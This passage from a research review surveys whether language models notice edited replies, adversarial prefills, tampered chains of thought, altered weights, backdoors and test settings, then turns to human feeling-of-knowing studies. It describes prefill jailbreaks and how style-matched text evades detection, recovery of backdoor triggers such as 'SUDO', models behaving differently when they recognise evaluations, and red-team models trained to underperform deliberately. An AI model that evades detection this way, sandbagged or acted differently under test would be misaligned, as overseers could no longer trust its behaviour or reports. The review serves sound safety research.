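Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement and subtracted the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. The difference was positive for all 19 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.54. This means the typical probability of the tokens the model chose was about 6% to 42% lower than in an unaltered answer (e^−0.06 ≈ 0.94, e^−0.54 ≈ 0.58).

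The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models detected an edit. An odd word makes any text harder to continue, whoever wrote it, and after several replacements the answer may be nonsense. The rise shows that the edit affected the models' computation, but not that the models treated the word as someone else's.

Three of the 19 models then served as a jury and sorted the replies into categories, which could overlap. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place. Replies much more often became incoherent, repeated themselves or fixated on the odd word (62–97% of cases). Under 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted, and no model exceeded 1.3%.

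| Model | Rise in surprisal | Remarks on the odd word | Derails | Still answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 14% | 82% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 82% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 | 1% | 79% | 36% |

The models with the largest rise in surprisal weren't the ones that most often commented on the odd word. Across all 19 models, the correlation between the rise in surprisal and the rate of commenting is about −0.2. Model size didn't clearly matter either, and models trained to reason before answering did only slightly better than similar models without that training.

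When a model did comment, it usually gave an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5-72B correctly said that a week has seven days, and the program then replaced its next "the" with "Rowboat". The model continued, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" It identified the wrong word but apologised for a slip it hadn't made. This resembles the invented "apple" in the injection experiments.

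The benchmark may understate what these models can report. The program replaces "the" even in a model's comments on the problem, which makes them harder to write. One model that tried to explain ended up with "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The models were also relatively small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and Cetoli ran many of them in compressed form.

### Disowning a harmful reply

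A stray "rowboat" is obviously a mistake, but an attacker would usually choose words that fit the conversation. In a common attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply, called a prefill, and the model continues it. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tried this on ten open-weight models with 1,085 harmful requests. They then asked each model, as Lindsey had, whether it had meant to say that. On requests where the prefill changed whether the model refused, the models described an average of 25.3% of the forced replies as intended.

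The models seem to have caught three-quarters of the attacks, but they also disowned about half of the replies they had written freely to the same requests, claiming only about 48%. The results below, for six of the models, count a disowned forced reply as a hit and a disowned free reply as a false alarm.

| Model | Disowns forced replies | Disowns its own replies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.3% | 13.2% | 2.3 |
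| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 56.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.6% | 16.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 54.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.4% | 85.5% | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.9% | 32.1% | −0.3 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the highest hit rate only because it labels almost every reply as not its own. Of the ten models, only Qwen3-14B separates the two kinds of reply well. The question is also ambiguous, because the attacker wrote only the opening of the reply and the model wrote the rest.

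Nguyen and colleagues also asked, in separate runs, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Qwen3-14B, the best model on the first question, denied tampering almost every time, whether the reply was prefilled or freely written. A model can therefore disown a reply and still deny that anyone interfered with it. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B also denied tampering almost every time, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B denied it 24 and 27 percentage points less often after a prefilled reply than after a freely written one.

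The models' reasons for disowning replies were mostly about the content. About half of the Llama models' explanations cited their policies, and about half of the Gemma models' cited a failure of their safety protocols. The Qwen models most often said only that they hadn't intended the output. A model that judges its earlier reply harmful could give any of these answers without detecting an edit.

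To test this, the researchers forced the models to begin their replies with harmless text unrelated to the request. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B then claimed the forced replies and their own at rates within one percentage point of each other. With harmful prefills and all 1,085 requests, the differences had been 22 and 42 points. These two models seem to react to harm rather than the edit itself. The two larger Gemma models behaved differently, and Gemma 3 27B distinguished its own replies from harmless forced ones better than from harmful ones (a difference of 34 points, compared with 13). It may have reacted to the change of subject, which would also be a useful warning sign.

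### The refusal direction and the limits of training

If models disown these replies because they are harmful, removing the refusal direction should change how often they do so. Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the weights of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In all six, the gap between how often the model claimed free replies and forced replies as its own shrank to six percentage points or less. Qwen3-14B claimed 74% of forced replies over the full set of requests, up from 42%.

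Removing the refusal direction made Gemma 3 27B much better at reporting injected concepts, but here it removed most of the model's ability to tell forced replies from free ones. The direction seems to suppress the first kind of report and support the second, so a single adjustment is unlikely to improve both.

Two things complicate this result. First, removing a random direction also reduced the difference in several models. In Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal direction, but in Gemma 3 27B it left the difference roughly unchanged. Second, a model without its refusal direction complies with more harmful requests on its own, so its free replies resemble the forced ones. The difference would therefore shrink even if the model detected prefills just as well as before.

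The researchers also trained nine models to claim their own replies and disown the forced ones. They compared supervised finetuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, and tested the models on a benchmark not used in training. All three methods improved performance on the intention question in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the claim rates for its own replies and for forced ones rose from 21 points to between 63 and 67. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, meaning that the model claimed more of its own replies.

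The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. On that question, Llama 3.1 8B's difference fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3 after training, and Gemma 3 12B also got worse. Learning to answer one question about forced replies didn't help the models recognise the same replies when the question changed.

Training also made most of the models more vulnerable to the attack. The share of attacks that produced a harmful reply from Gemma 3 27B rose from 39.6% to as much as 68.2%, although the training never rewarded harmful text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because the same weights produce both the continuation and the later answer about it. Rivera and Africa found a similar side effect when they trained models to report steering. An operator who trains a model to report an attack therefore has to check whether the attack has become more effective.

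### Frontier models and harmless opinions

Using harmless text avoids much of this confusion between detecting an edit and objecting to its content. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. They asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

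Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, detected between 9% and 35% of the edits, depending on where they were. It gave no false alarms. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%. It did best on edited reasoning, but that test was somewhat artificial because the researchers couldn't edit the hidden reasoning of closed models. Instead, they placed a passage marked as thinking in the visible reply.

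Models could also resist an edit by returning to their usual preference, whether or not they later reported the edit. Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the edits to its reasoning, more than it detected. When the researchers forced the start of its answer, it detected the edit but went along with it in 28% of trials, and resisted without detecting it in 12%. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, it detected the edit but went along with it in 4% of trials, and resisted without detecting it in 28%. Across all models, kinds of edit and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

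Resistance and detection also depend on different features of the text. Models resisted much more often when the inserted text argued against their usual preference than when it argued for it. Style mattered more for detection. Claude models detected many more edits when a different model had rephrased the inserted reasoning, but rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they resisted. Inserted text that imitated the target model's own replies was harder to detect, so an attacker with samples of a model's writing could probably keep the model from reporting many edits.

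### Clues that have little to do with authorship

Wang and colleagues also used longer transcripts that were closer to real safety tests. In one set, the inserted replies described serious misconduct by the model, and Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of them. The researchers had no examples of such misconduct written by Opus 4.5 itself, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. The model may have answered "not me" because the behaviour was bad, not because it recognised that the replies had been inserted.

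With harmless transcripts, the results depended heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from other models' fairly well on coding tasks but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones, so its high rate of correctly rejecting other models' transcripts is little evidence that it could tell them from its own.

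When the testing software reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for saying "not me". Removing them substantially changed the results. Leftover formatting can be good evidence that text came from elsewhere, but this clue would disappear if an attacker formatted the text properly. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier report from some of the same researchers, also describes the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets.

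### Edited reasoning

Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Editing it can change the answer, and people who test or monitor models sometimes edit it deliberately. For a 2025 post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues edited the chains of thought of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on maths problems. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the models rarely flagged the changes, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

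Napa and colleagues extended this work to four open-weight models and three sets of exam questions. They edited half of the chains of thought and told the models that an edit was possible. Most detection accuracies were only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and many weren't significantly better. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of a chain of thought, accuracy on two of the three question sets was mostly indistinguishable from chance. Replacing the whole chain with another model's was about as hard to detect. The models generally did no better when they had to report the edit while still reasoning.

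The researchers then checked whether models know their own reasoning better than other models'. They repeated the test with chains of thought from a different model, again editing half of them. None of the four models did significantly better with its own reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models use a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning, which doesn't require remembering what they had been about to write.

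In a further test that supports this view, the researchers told each model what kind of edit they had made to a single step and asked it to find the step. On one question set, the models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They found paraphrased or missing steps only a few per cent of the time. An irrelevant step stands out to any reader, but a good paraphrase leaves nothing odd in the text, so finding it would require some record of the original wording.

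Lindsey's experiment suggests that Opus 4.1 can use such a record, at least for a single word. The two results may be compatible, because a random word conflicts sharply with the model's prediction, while a paraphrase may be nearly as probable as the original. A model also picks each word at random from many likely ones, so an unexpected word could be its own. Opus 4.1 may also be better at detecting edits. Napa and colleagues couldn't test closed frontier models, because their providers don't let outsiders edit the chain of thought.

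### From registering an edit to reporting it

To give a useful report, a model that reacts to odd text must also attribute the oddity to interference and say so, often without being asked. Models can fail at either step. In Cetoli's benchmark, every model's probabilities changed, but hardly any reply mentioned a substitution. Qwen3-14B disowned most of the harmful forced replies while denying that anyone had tampered with them.

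Models are better at noticing edits when asked about them directly. Wang and colleagues replaced some of the assistant's replies in conversations, then asked 14 models how likely it was that a given reply was a replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a randomly chosen replacement a higher probability than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned that a reply wasn't theirs, and they rarely did. Similarly, the models that Napa and colleagues tested performed at chance when they weren't warned that someone might have edited their reasoning.

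More detailed questions raise detection further. With the most effective prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning, compared with 35% in the main test. Warning models before they replied also raised detection, but it increased false alarms on unedited text, so some of that gain came from models reporting edits more often whether or not there were any.

Nobody has traced why these reactions don't show up in models' replies. With injected concepts, the last layers often weaken a signal that is strong earlier on, and something similar could happen with edited text. A simpler explanation is that slips and typos are far more common in ordinary writing than secret edits, so an apology is the more likely continuation. Either way, an operator who waits for the model to mention an edit will miss most of the edits it could have reported. Asking the model afterwards works better, especially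 asking whether it meant what it said, since some models deny tampering whether or not it happened. An operator with access to the probabilities can also check directly for a rise in surprisal.

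## Does a model notice altered weights, backdoors or unfamiliar inputs?

Someone who edits a model's reply leaves the model itself intact, so the weights that would have written the original can judge the replacement. Finetuning, or direct editing of the weights, removes that advantage, because the altered weights also produce the judgment. In the notation of *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a finetuned model has the weights

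θ′ = θ₀ + τ

where θ₀ is the original weights and τ is the change. To report that τ isn't zero, the model needs some trace of θ₀, but it runs only on θ′.

An injected vector is inconsistent with the rest of the model's computation, but finetuning adjusts many layers together, so the new activations may be consistent with one another. Finetuning could also strengthen the default "No" answer in a model like Gemma 3 27B until the model never reports anything, or weaken it until the model always reports something.

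Backdoors and unfamiliar inputs are hard to notice for other reasons. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, so there may be little to detect until the trigger appears. To notice an unfamiliar input, the model would have to recognise that the text differs from its training data, and it has no copy of that data to check.

### Swapping in a finetuned model

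Vogel came closest to testing directly whether a model notices altered weights. A copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that finetuning had made broadly misaligned processed the opening of a conversation. The original model then continued from that copy's key-value cache and answered a question about an injected thought. With the document about introspection in the prompt, the swap raised the probability of "yes" from 0.76% to 6.0%. Vogel couldn't extract any useful description of what had changed, so this looked like a signal that the weights had been altered, with no information about how.

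Vogel's control questions don't seem to support that reading, because they provide no evidence that the swap affected the detection question more. The average probability of "yes" on the controls rose only from 0.001% to 0.016%, but the odds rose about sixteenfold, compared with about eightfold on the detection question. This comparison is rough because the control figures are rounded averages.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later added questions on which the model is undecided, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Averaged over their prompts, the swap raised "yes" by 11.9 percentage points on these questions and by 0.8 points on those about introspection. They no longer interpret the result as detection.

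This test was easier than the real problem because the model answered with its original weights. It only had to detect that different weights had produced the cache, whereas a permanently altered model would have to detect the change using its altered weights. Still, the experiment covered only one finetuned copy, and other changes might be easier to detect.

A "yes" to a question about finetuning would be hard to interpret, because a model falsely told about finetuning may give the same answer after a concept injection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a test with this kind of false information, Qwen2.5-72B distinguished injected from undisturbed trials with 96.6% accuracy. No published experiment appears to have permanently altered a model's weights, asked it only whether anything had changed, and compared its answers with those of the unaltered model.

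### Describing a behaviour without detecting a change

Several studies test whether finetuned models can describe how they behave, which is a different ability from noticing that they have been changed. A model trained to play down car safety problems could report that it does so without having any sign that it once behaved differently. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises a study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and the ratings shifted appropriately after realignment. An operator could compare such ratings before and after an update, but the operator, not the model, would be supplying the earlier ratings.

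Models rarely describe their hidden behaviours without being trained to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hidden behaviours to Qwen3 models of three sizes and asked them general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. The models described the behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better.

The researchers then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of LoRA weights, to make finetuned models describe their own behaviour. They attached it to many finetuned copies of one base model. On behaviours not included in its training, the adapter raised the rate to 37.7% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% in the largest. Even a bias vector at a single layer more than doubled the untrained rate, so the models probably already contained some of the information.

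Shenoy and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the missing reference state, using two hidden behaviours that the models had never revealed under direct questioning. When a behaviour was new relative to the base model used to train the adapter, the adapter reported it in 22% or 26% of replies. When the behaviour was already in that base model, and so in every copy the adapter learned from, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A model can therefore describe something that has always been part of it, but less often.

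The adapter can also indicate a problem without identifying it. On two models that a red team had trained to underperform deliberately, it couldn't describe the specific behaviour, but it mentioned some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies, versus 15.8% for comparable models without that behaviour. That is a d′ of about 0.6 per reply, too weak to trust a single answer. The adapter also often falsely reports behaviours from its training set, especially when researchers attach it to the unmodified base model, which shouldn't trigger an alarm.

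An operator who has the original weights can look for a backdoor without relying on the altered model's own account. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a separate model that read a one-page summary of each weight change flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones, though it missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that diagnoses its own failures and edits the weights behind them. Each session starts from the base weights, and in one version the model checks its edit on reserved practice problems before submitting it. Test scores show whether the edit worked, so the model doesn't need to sense any change.

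### Can a model tell that it has a backdoor?

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that finetuned models can sometimes describe the behaviours they have learned. Backdoors were harder for models to describe. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware* that Betley's team showed a backdoored model an example of its bad output, asked it to write a prompt that would produce that output, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. After ordinary finetuning, the models failed to include it.

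The likely reason is the reversal curse. A model that has learned "this trigger leads to that behaviour" often can't produce the reverse, "that behaviour comes from this trigger". Betley and colleagues had more success when they also trained on each example in reverse order, but only with simple backdoors and large models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

Shen and colleagues tried smaller models and more complex backdoors. They asked each model for its trigger, took the best of several guesses, and scored it as

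awareness = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

where s is the real trigger, s′ is the guess, and the fraction measures how much of their combined text they share. Ordinary finetuning gave a score of 0. Reversed examples gave 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and a program attached it to ten requests and measured how often the backdoored model misbehaved. The reward was

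R = (A + A·B) / 2

where A is the share of requests on which the trigger worked and B is higher for shorter triggers. After this training, models with five different backdoors scored between 0.54 and 1.0. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training. One model first guessed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request in front of it, then the half-right "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and finally the true trigger, "SUDO".

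The training rewards guesses that work when tried on the backdoored model, so it is a guided search, and its success doesn't show that the model detected anything wrong with itself. The model with a coding backdoor, for example, found many phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write insecure code. The search is still useful, because retraining one model to behave safely on the recovered triggers cut the attack's success rate from 79.4% to 4.7%.

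The awareness score can't detect a content-free signal, because a model that correctly said "I have a backdoor, but I don't know the trigger" would score zero. Every model scored had a backdoor, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated. The prompts also didn't contain the trigger, so these experiments don't test whether the model registers anything unusual while a trigger is active, which is when an alarm would be most valuable.

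### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is a test. It is the best-studied case of a model detecting that a situation is artificial when nobody has tampered with its activations or weights. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

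Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition of being tested in the activations of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt began with something like "You are talking to a real user" and the other with something like "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They took the difference in activations within each pair and averaged it across the pairs to get a direction, much like a concept vector. A new prompt's position along this direction shows how test-like the prompt appears.

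They measured success as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But when another model graded 3,000 replies from each model for signs of awareness, it found none in 93.9% to 99.8% of them.

Heidari and colleagues also found almost no relation between the two measures across individual prompts. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for random directions. This result is weaker than it looks because all the prompts in the comparison were tests and nearly all the replies scored zero, leaving little variation to correlate. The direction does influence what models write. Adding it to the activations raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. However, steering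 towards the idea of a test could simply make a model mention tests, just as an "ocean" vector makes it mention the sea.

Frontier models can more often say that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because its frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Of these, 24 beat chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this success came from the format. On a set of prompts that included real requests laid out like benchmark questions and tests written casually, the best score fell to 0.622 and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Format may also explain part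 of what Heidari and colleagues found, since they compared real chats with benchmark questions.

Rewriting the prompts for another set of questions lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a classifier trained on activations from the original wording still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of at least 0.98. As with injected thoughts, the activations contained a signal that didn't appear in the answers, though the model may never use it.

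Across models, the strength of the internal signal didn't predict how well a model could identify tests when asked (a correlation of −0.11). Nayan and colleagues compared 15 pairs of measures and found only one significant correlation, which was that models that were better at identifying tests were less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests.

A model's behaviour can also change without any comment in its reasoning. When Nayan and colleagues presented the same tasks to one reasoning model as hypothetical instead of real, its outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in only 3.9% of its reasoning under the hypothetical framing, up from 1.7% under the real one. An alarm triggered only by statements such as "this looks like a test" would miss most of these cases.

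Evaluation awareness isn't a content-free signal, however, because the question and the classifier both specify what to look for. The test may also be familiar. Benchmark questions are common online, so a model may recognise one because it has seen many like it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes something closer to a content-free report. Its design calls for a model that prints the symbol § whenever it recognises a test and never mentions the test in words. A reader who didn't know the code would learn only that something had triggered the symbol. But the symbol always means that the model has recognised a test, and nothing in the design would make the model print it for other oddities.

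### When unfamiliar data looks more likely

An older way to catch unfamiliar inputs is to check how probable a generative model rates them, since a model trained on one kind of data should assign low probability to other kinds. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained an image model called Glow on one set of pictures and measured how many bits per number it needed to encode others, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

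| Trained on | Tested on | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | New photographs of the same kind | 3.46 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Images of a single colour | 0.59 |
| Pictures of clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.96 |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model needed about 3,300 fewer bits to encode a typical house number than a typical photograph of the kind it had trained on. Two other types of image model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. A model trained on house numbers instead didn't assign a higher probability to the photographs than to the house numbers.

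The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues propose is that the house numbers sit inside the range of the photographs, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose that the model is a bell curve with variance σ², and that the training data and the new data have the same mean as the curve. Then

average log p(new) − average log p(training) = (σ²_training − σ²_new) / 2σ²

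The difference is positive whenever the new data vary less, because they lie closer to the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this for a restricted form of Glow. Their result also correctly predicts that turning images greyer, which reduces their variation, raises their likelihood.

A follow-up by the same group, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), argues that the most likely inputs needn't be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it practically never happens, because an enormous number of sequences contain about 100 tails. A likelihood far too high should therefore count as a warning, just like one far too low. A test based on this idea caught several of the cases that plain likelihood had missed.

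Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain why such models never generate the simple images to which they assign such high likelihood. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) Density can be very high in a region so small that it contains almost no probability. They improved detection by combining likelihood with an estimate of how many independent ways the data can vary near a given point. But *Resultant* (2024) still calls the fundamental reasons unresolved, and *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar data better than fully trained ones.

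Likelihood may be a better guide for text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used OLMo models, whose training data is public, and found that their perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal, closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that data. But likelihood can mislead for text as it does for single-colour images, since one word repeated hundreds of times is strange yet easy to predict. A common remedy, which *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reviews, is to compare the model's likelihood with that from a second distribution representing unfamiliar data. Having a comparison improves detection here, as it does with altered weights.

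All these methods read a number from the model rather than asking it anything. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can report that an input is unfamiliar without saying what is unfamiliar about it, with ordinary inputs included to measure false alarms. The nearest evidence is that Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported injected thoughts when given the gaslight prompts.

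## What makes a human feeling of knowing right or wrong?

Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still feel that they know it, and may then pick it out of a list. Psychologists have studied this feeling of knowing since the 1960s. They have learned a good deal about when to trust it, because an experimenter can check whether the person knows the answer.

### Testing a feeling against a later answer

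Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the standard test in two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people. People first try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they can't, they judge whether they know the answer anyway. They then take a recognition test, choosing from a list such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), who give this example, point out that recognition is generally a more sensitive test of memory than recall. It can therefore reveal differences between answers that people failed to recall.

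Hart found that the feeling was a fairly accurate guide to what people had in memory. Many later studies agree that it predicts recognition better than chance, though far from perfectly. They often measure its accuracy with a correlation called gamma. The researcher takes every pair of questions to which one person gave different ratings and recognised only one of the answers. A pair agrees if the higher rating went with the recognised answer:

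γ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs)

If γ is 0.5, three-quarters of the pairs agree. A γ of zero means that the feeling doesn't predict recognition, and a negative γ means that stronger feelings go with worse recognition. Gamma only compares a person's ratings with one another, so someone can have a high gamma and still be far too confident overall.

### Does the feeling read memory directly?

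Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor, separate from retrieval, that detects whether an answer is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to a computer disk's directory, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned, and it would explain why the feeling of knowing is usually right. The idea also matches the experience, since people who feel they know a word they can't recall often seem to sense the word itself, as Koriat (1994) acknowledges in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*.

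The main evidence for this direct-access view was that the feeling predicts recognition. But accuracy alone doesn't show where the feeling comes from, because people can predict many things from indirect signs. Koriat also argues that the usual version of Hart's method is partly circular. Suppose a person has to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. The experimenter moves on if they say "Andorra", but if they say "Liechtenstein", asks how likely they are to recognise the answer, which reveals that Liechtenstein is wrong. Someone who had been torn between the two can now be sure of knowing the answer, without having monitored anything.

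The feeling also depends on the question. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and asked for the words. Some definitions were consistently more likely than others to leave the word on the tip of people's tongues. How strongly a definition made people feel at first that they knew the word was largely independent of how well it brought the right word to mind, so a definition can make people feel that they know a word without helping them find it.

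The direct-access view lost more ground when researchers found ways to change the feeling without changing what people remembered.

### Familiar questions feel answerable

According to the cue-familiarity theory, which Lynne Reder proposed in 1987, people get a feeling of knowing when a question seems familiar. In Reder's early experiments, people judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words beforehand made people more likely to think they could answer those questions, but no more likely to recall or recognise the answers.

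Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested the theory with arithmetic. People saw additions and multiplications of two-digit numbers, such as 24 × 36, and had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. They had to answer quickly if they chose to retrieve it, but had much longer if they chose to calculate. Some problems came up many times, so people could learn the answers. Other problems put familiar numbers into new combinations. After practising 25 + 39, people were more likely to say they knew the answer to 25 × 39, although they had seen only the sum. People were more likely to say they knew an answer when they had seen the parts of the problem more often, regardless of whether they had the answer in memory.

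In a later experiment by Schunn, Reder and colleagues, people saw some problems repeatedly but didn't have enough time to work out the answers. Repetition still increased their feeling of knowing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot review this research in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (2001) and count the result as further support for cue familiarity.

These quick judgments come before any serious attempt to remember, whereas Hart asked people after they had tried and failed. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, studied the feeling after a failure, using pairs of words. The experimenter later shows the first word, called the cue, and the person has to recall the second, called the target. The researchers made half of the cues more familiar by having people rate them for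 pleasantness beforehand, and made some targets more memorable by having people generate those words instead of reading them.

In Schwartz and Metcalfe's first two experiments, more familiar cues produced stronger feelings of knowing but no better recall. When people generated the target words themselves, they recalled more of them, but their feelings of knowing didn't change. If people were sensing the stored word, a better-learned word should have produced a stronger feeling. But in a third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, presenting either cues or targets after people had first tried to answer strengthened the feeling.

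Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) varied how familiar cues were by having people learn two lists of word pairs. Some cues appeared in both lists with different targets. For example, "table–horse" might be followed by "table–river". When people couldn't recall a target from the second list, they had a stronger feeling of knowing it if its cue had also been in the first list. Repeating the targets instead of the cues had no such effect. Learning "horse" doesn't help people remember "river", so the repeated cue made the answer seem better known than it was.

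People seem to conclude that they don't know an answer when the question is unfamiliar. In experiments that Koriat and Levy-Sadot review, researchers made questions more familiar without teaching people the answers. People then took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed, wrongly, to know the answer.

### The more that comes to mind, the stronger the feeling

According to Koriat's accessibility theory, the feeling of knowing comes from the search for the answer. Even a failed search may bring back a few letters, the sound of the word or the occasion when the person learned it. The theory holds that people can't directly tell whether these fragments are correct, so the feeling depends on how many there are and how easily they come to mind.

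Koriat was once trying to remember who wrote a book on thinking, and was fairly sure that the name contained a W and an N, and perhaps an S. A friend suggested Wason, who had edited a different book. Koriat realised that the letters had come from that name, set them aside and eventually remembered McKellar, which contains none of the three. The strong feeling of knowing the name was correct, but according to Koriat it came from fragments of the wrong name.

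Earlier researchers had also linked the feeling to partial information, but only to correct information. Schacter and Worling (1985), in *Attribute Information and the Feeling-of-Knowing*, found that people were better at identifying attributes of words they couldn't recall, such as whether the meaning was good or bad, when they felt they knew the words. In a 1973 experiment by Blake, people trying to remember three letters had a positive feeling of knowing 32% of the time when they got none right and 73% of the time when they got two right. Koriat objects that these studies made people guess and then counted only the correct information. The original puzzle remains, because the studies don't explain how people could tell which of their guesses were correct.

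Koriat therefore let people choose what to report. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second per string. After each string, they named the ink colours of words for about 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could, rated their chances of recognising the string from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

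| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Correct recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

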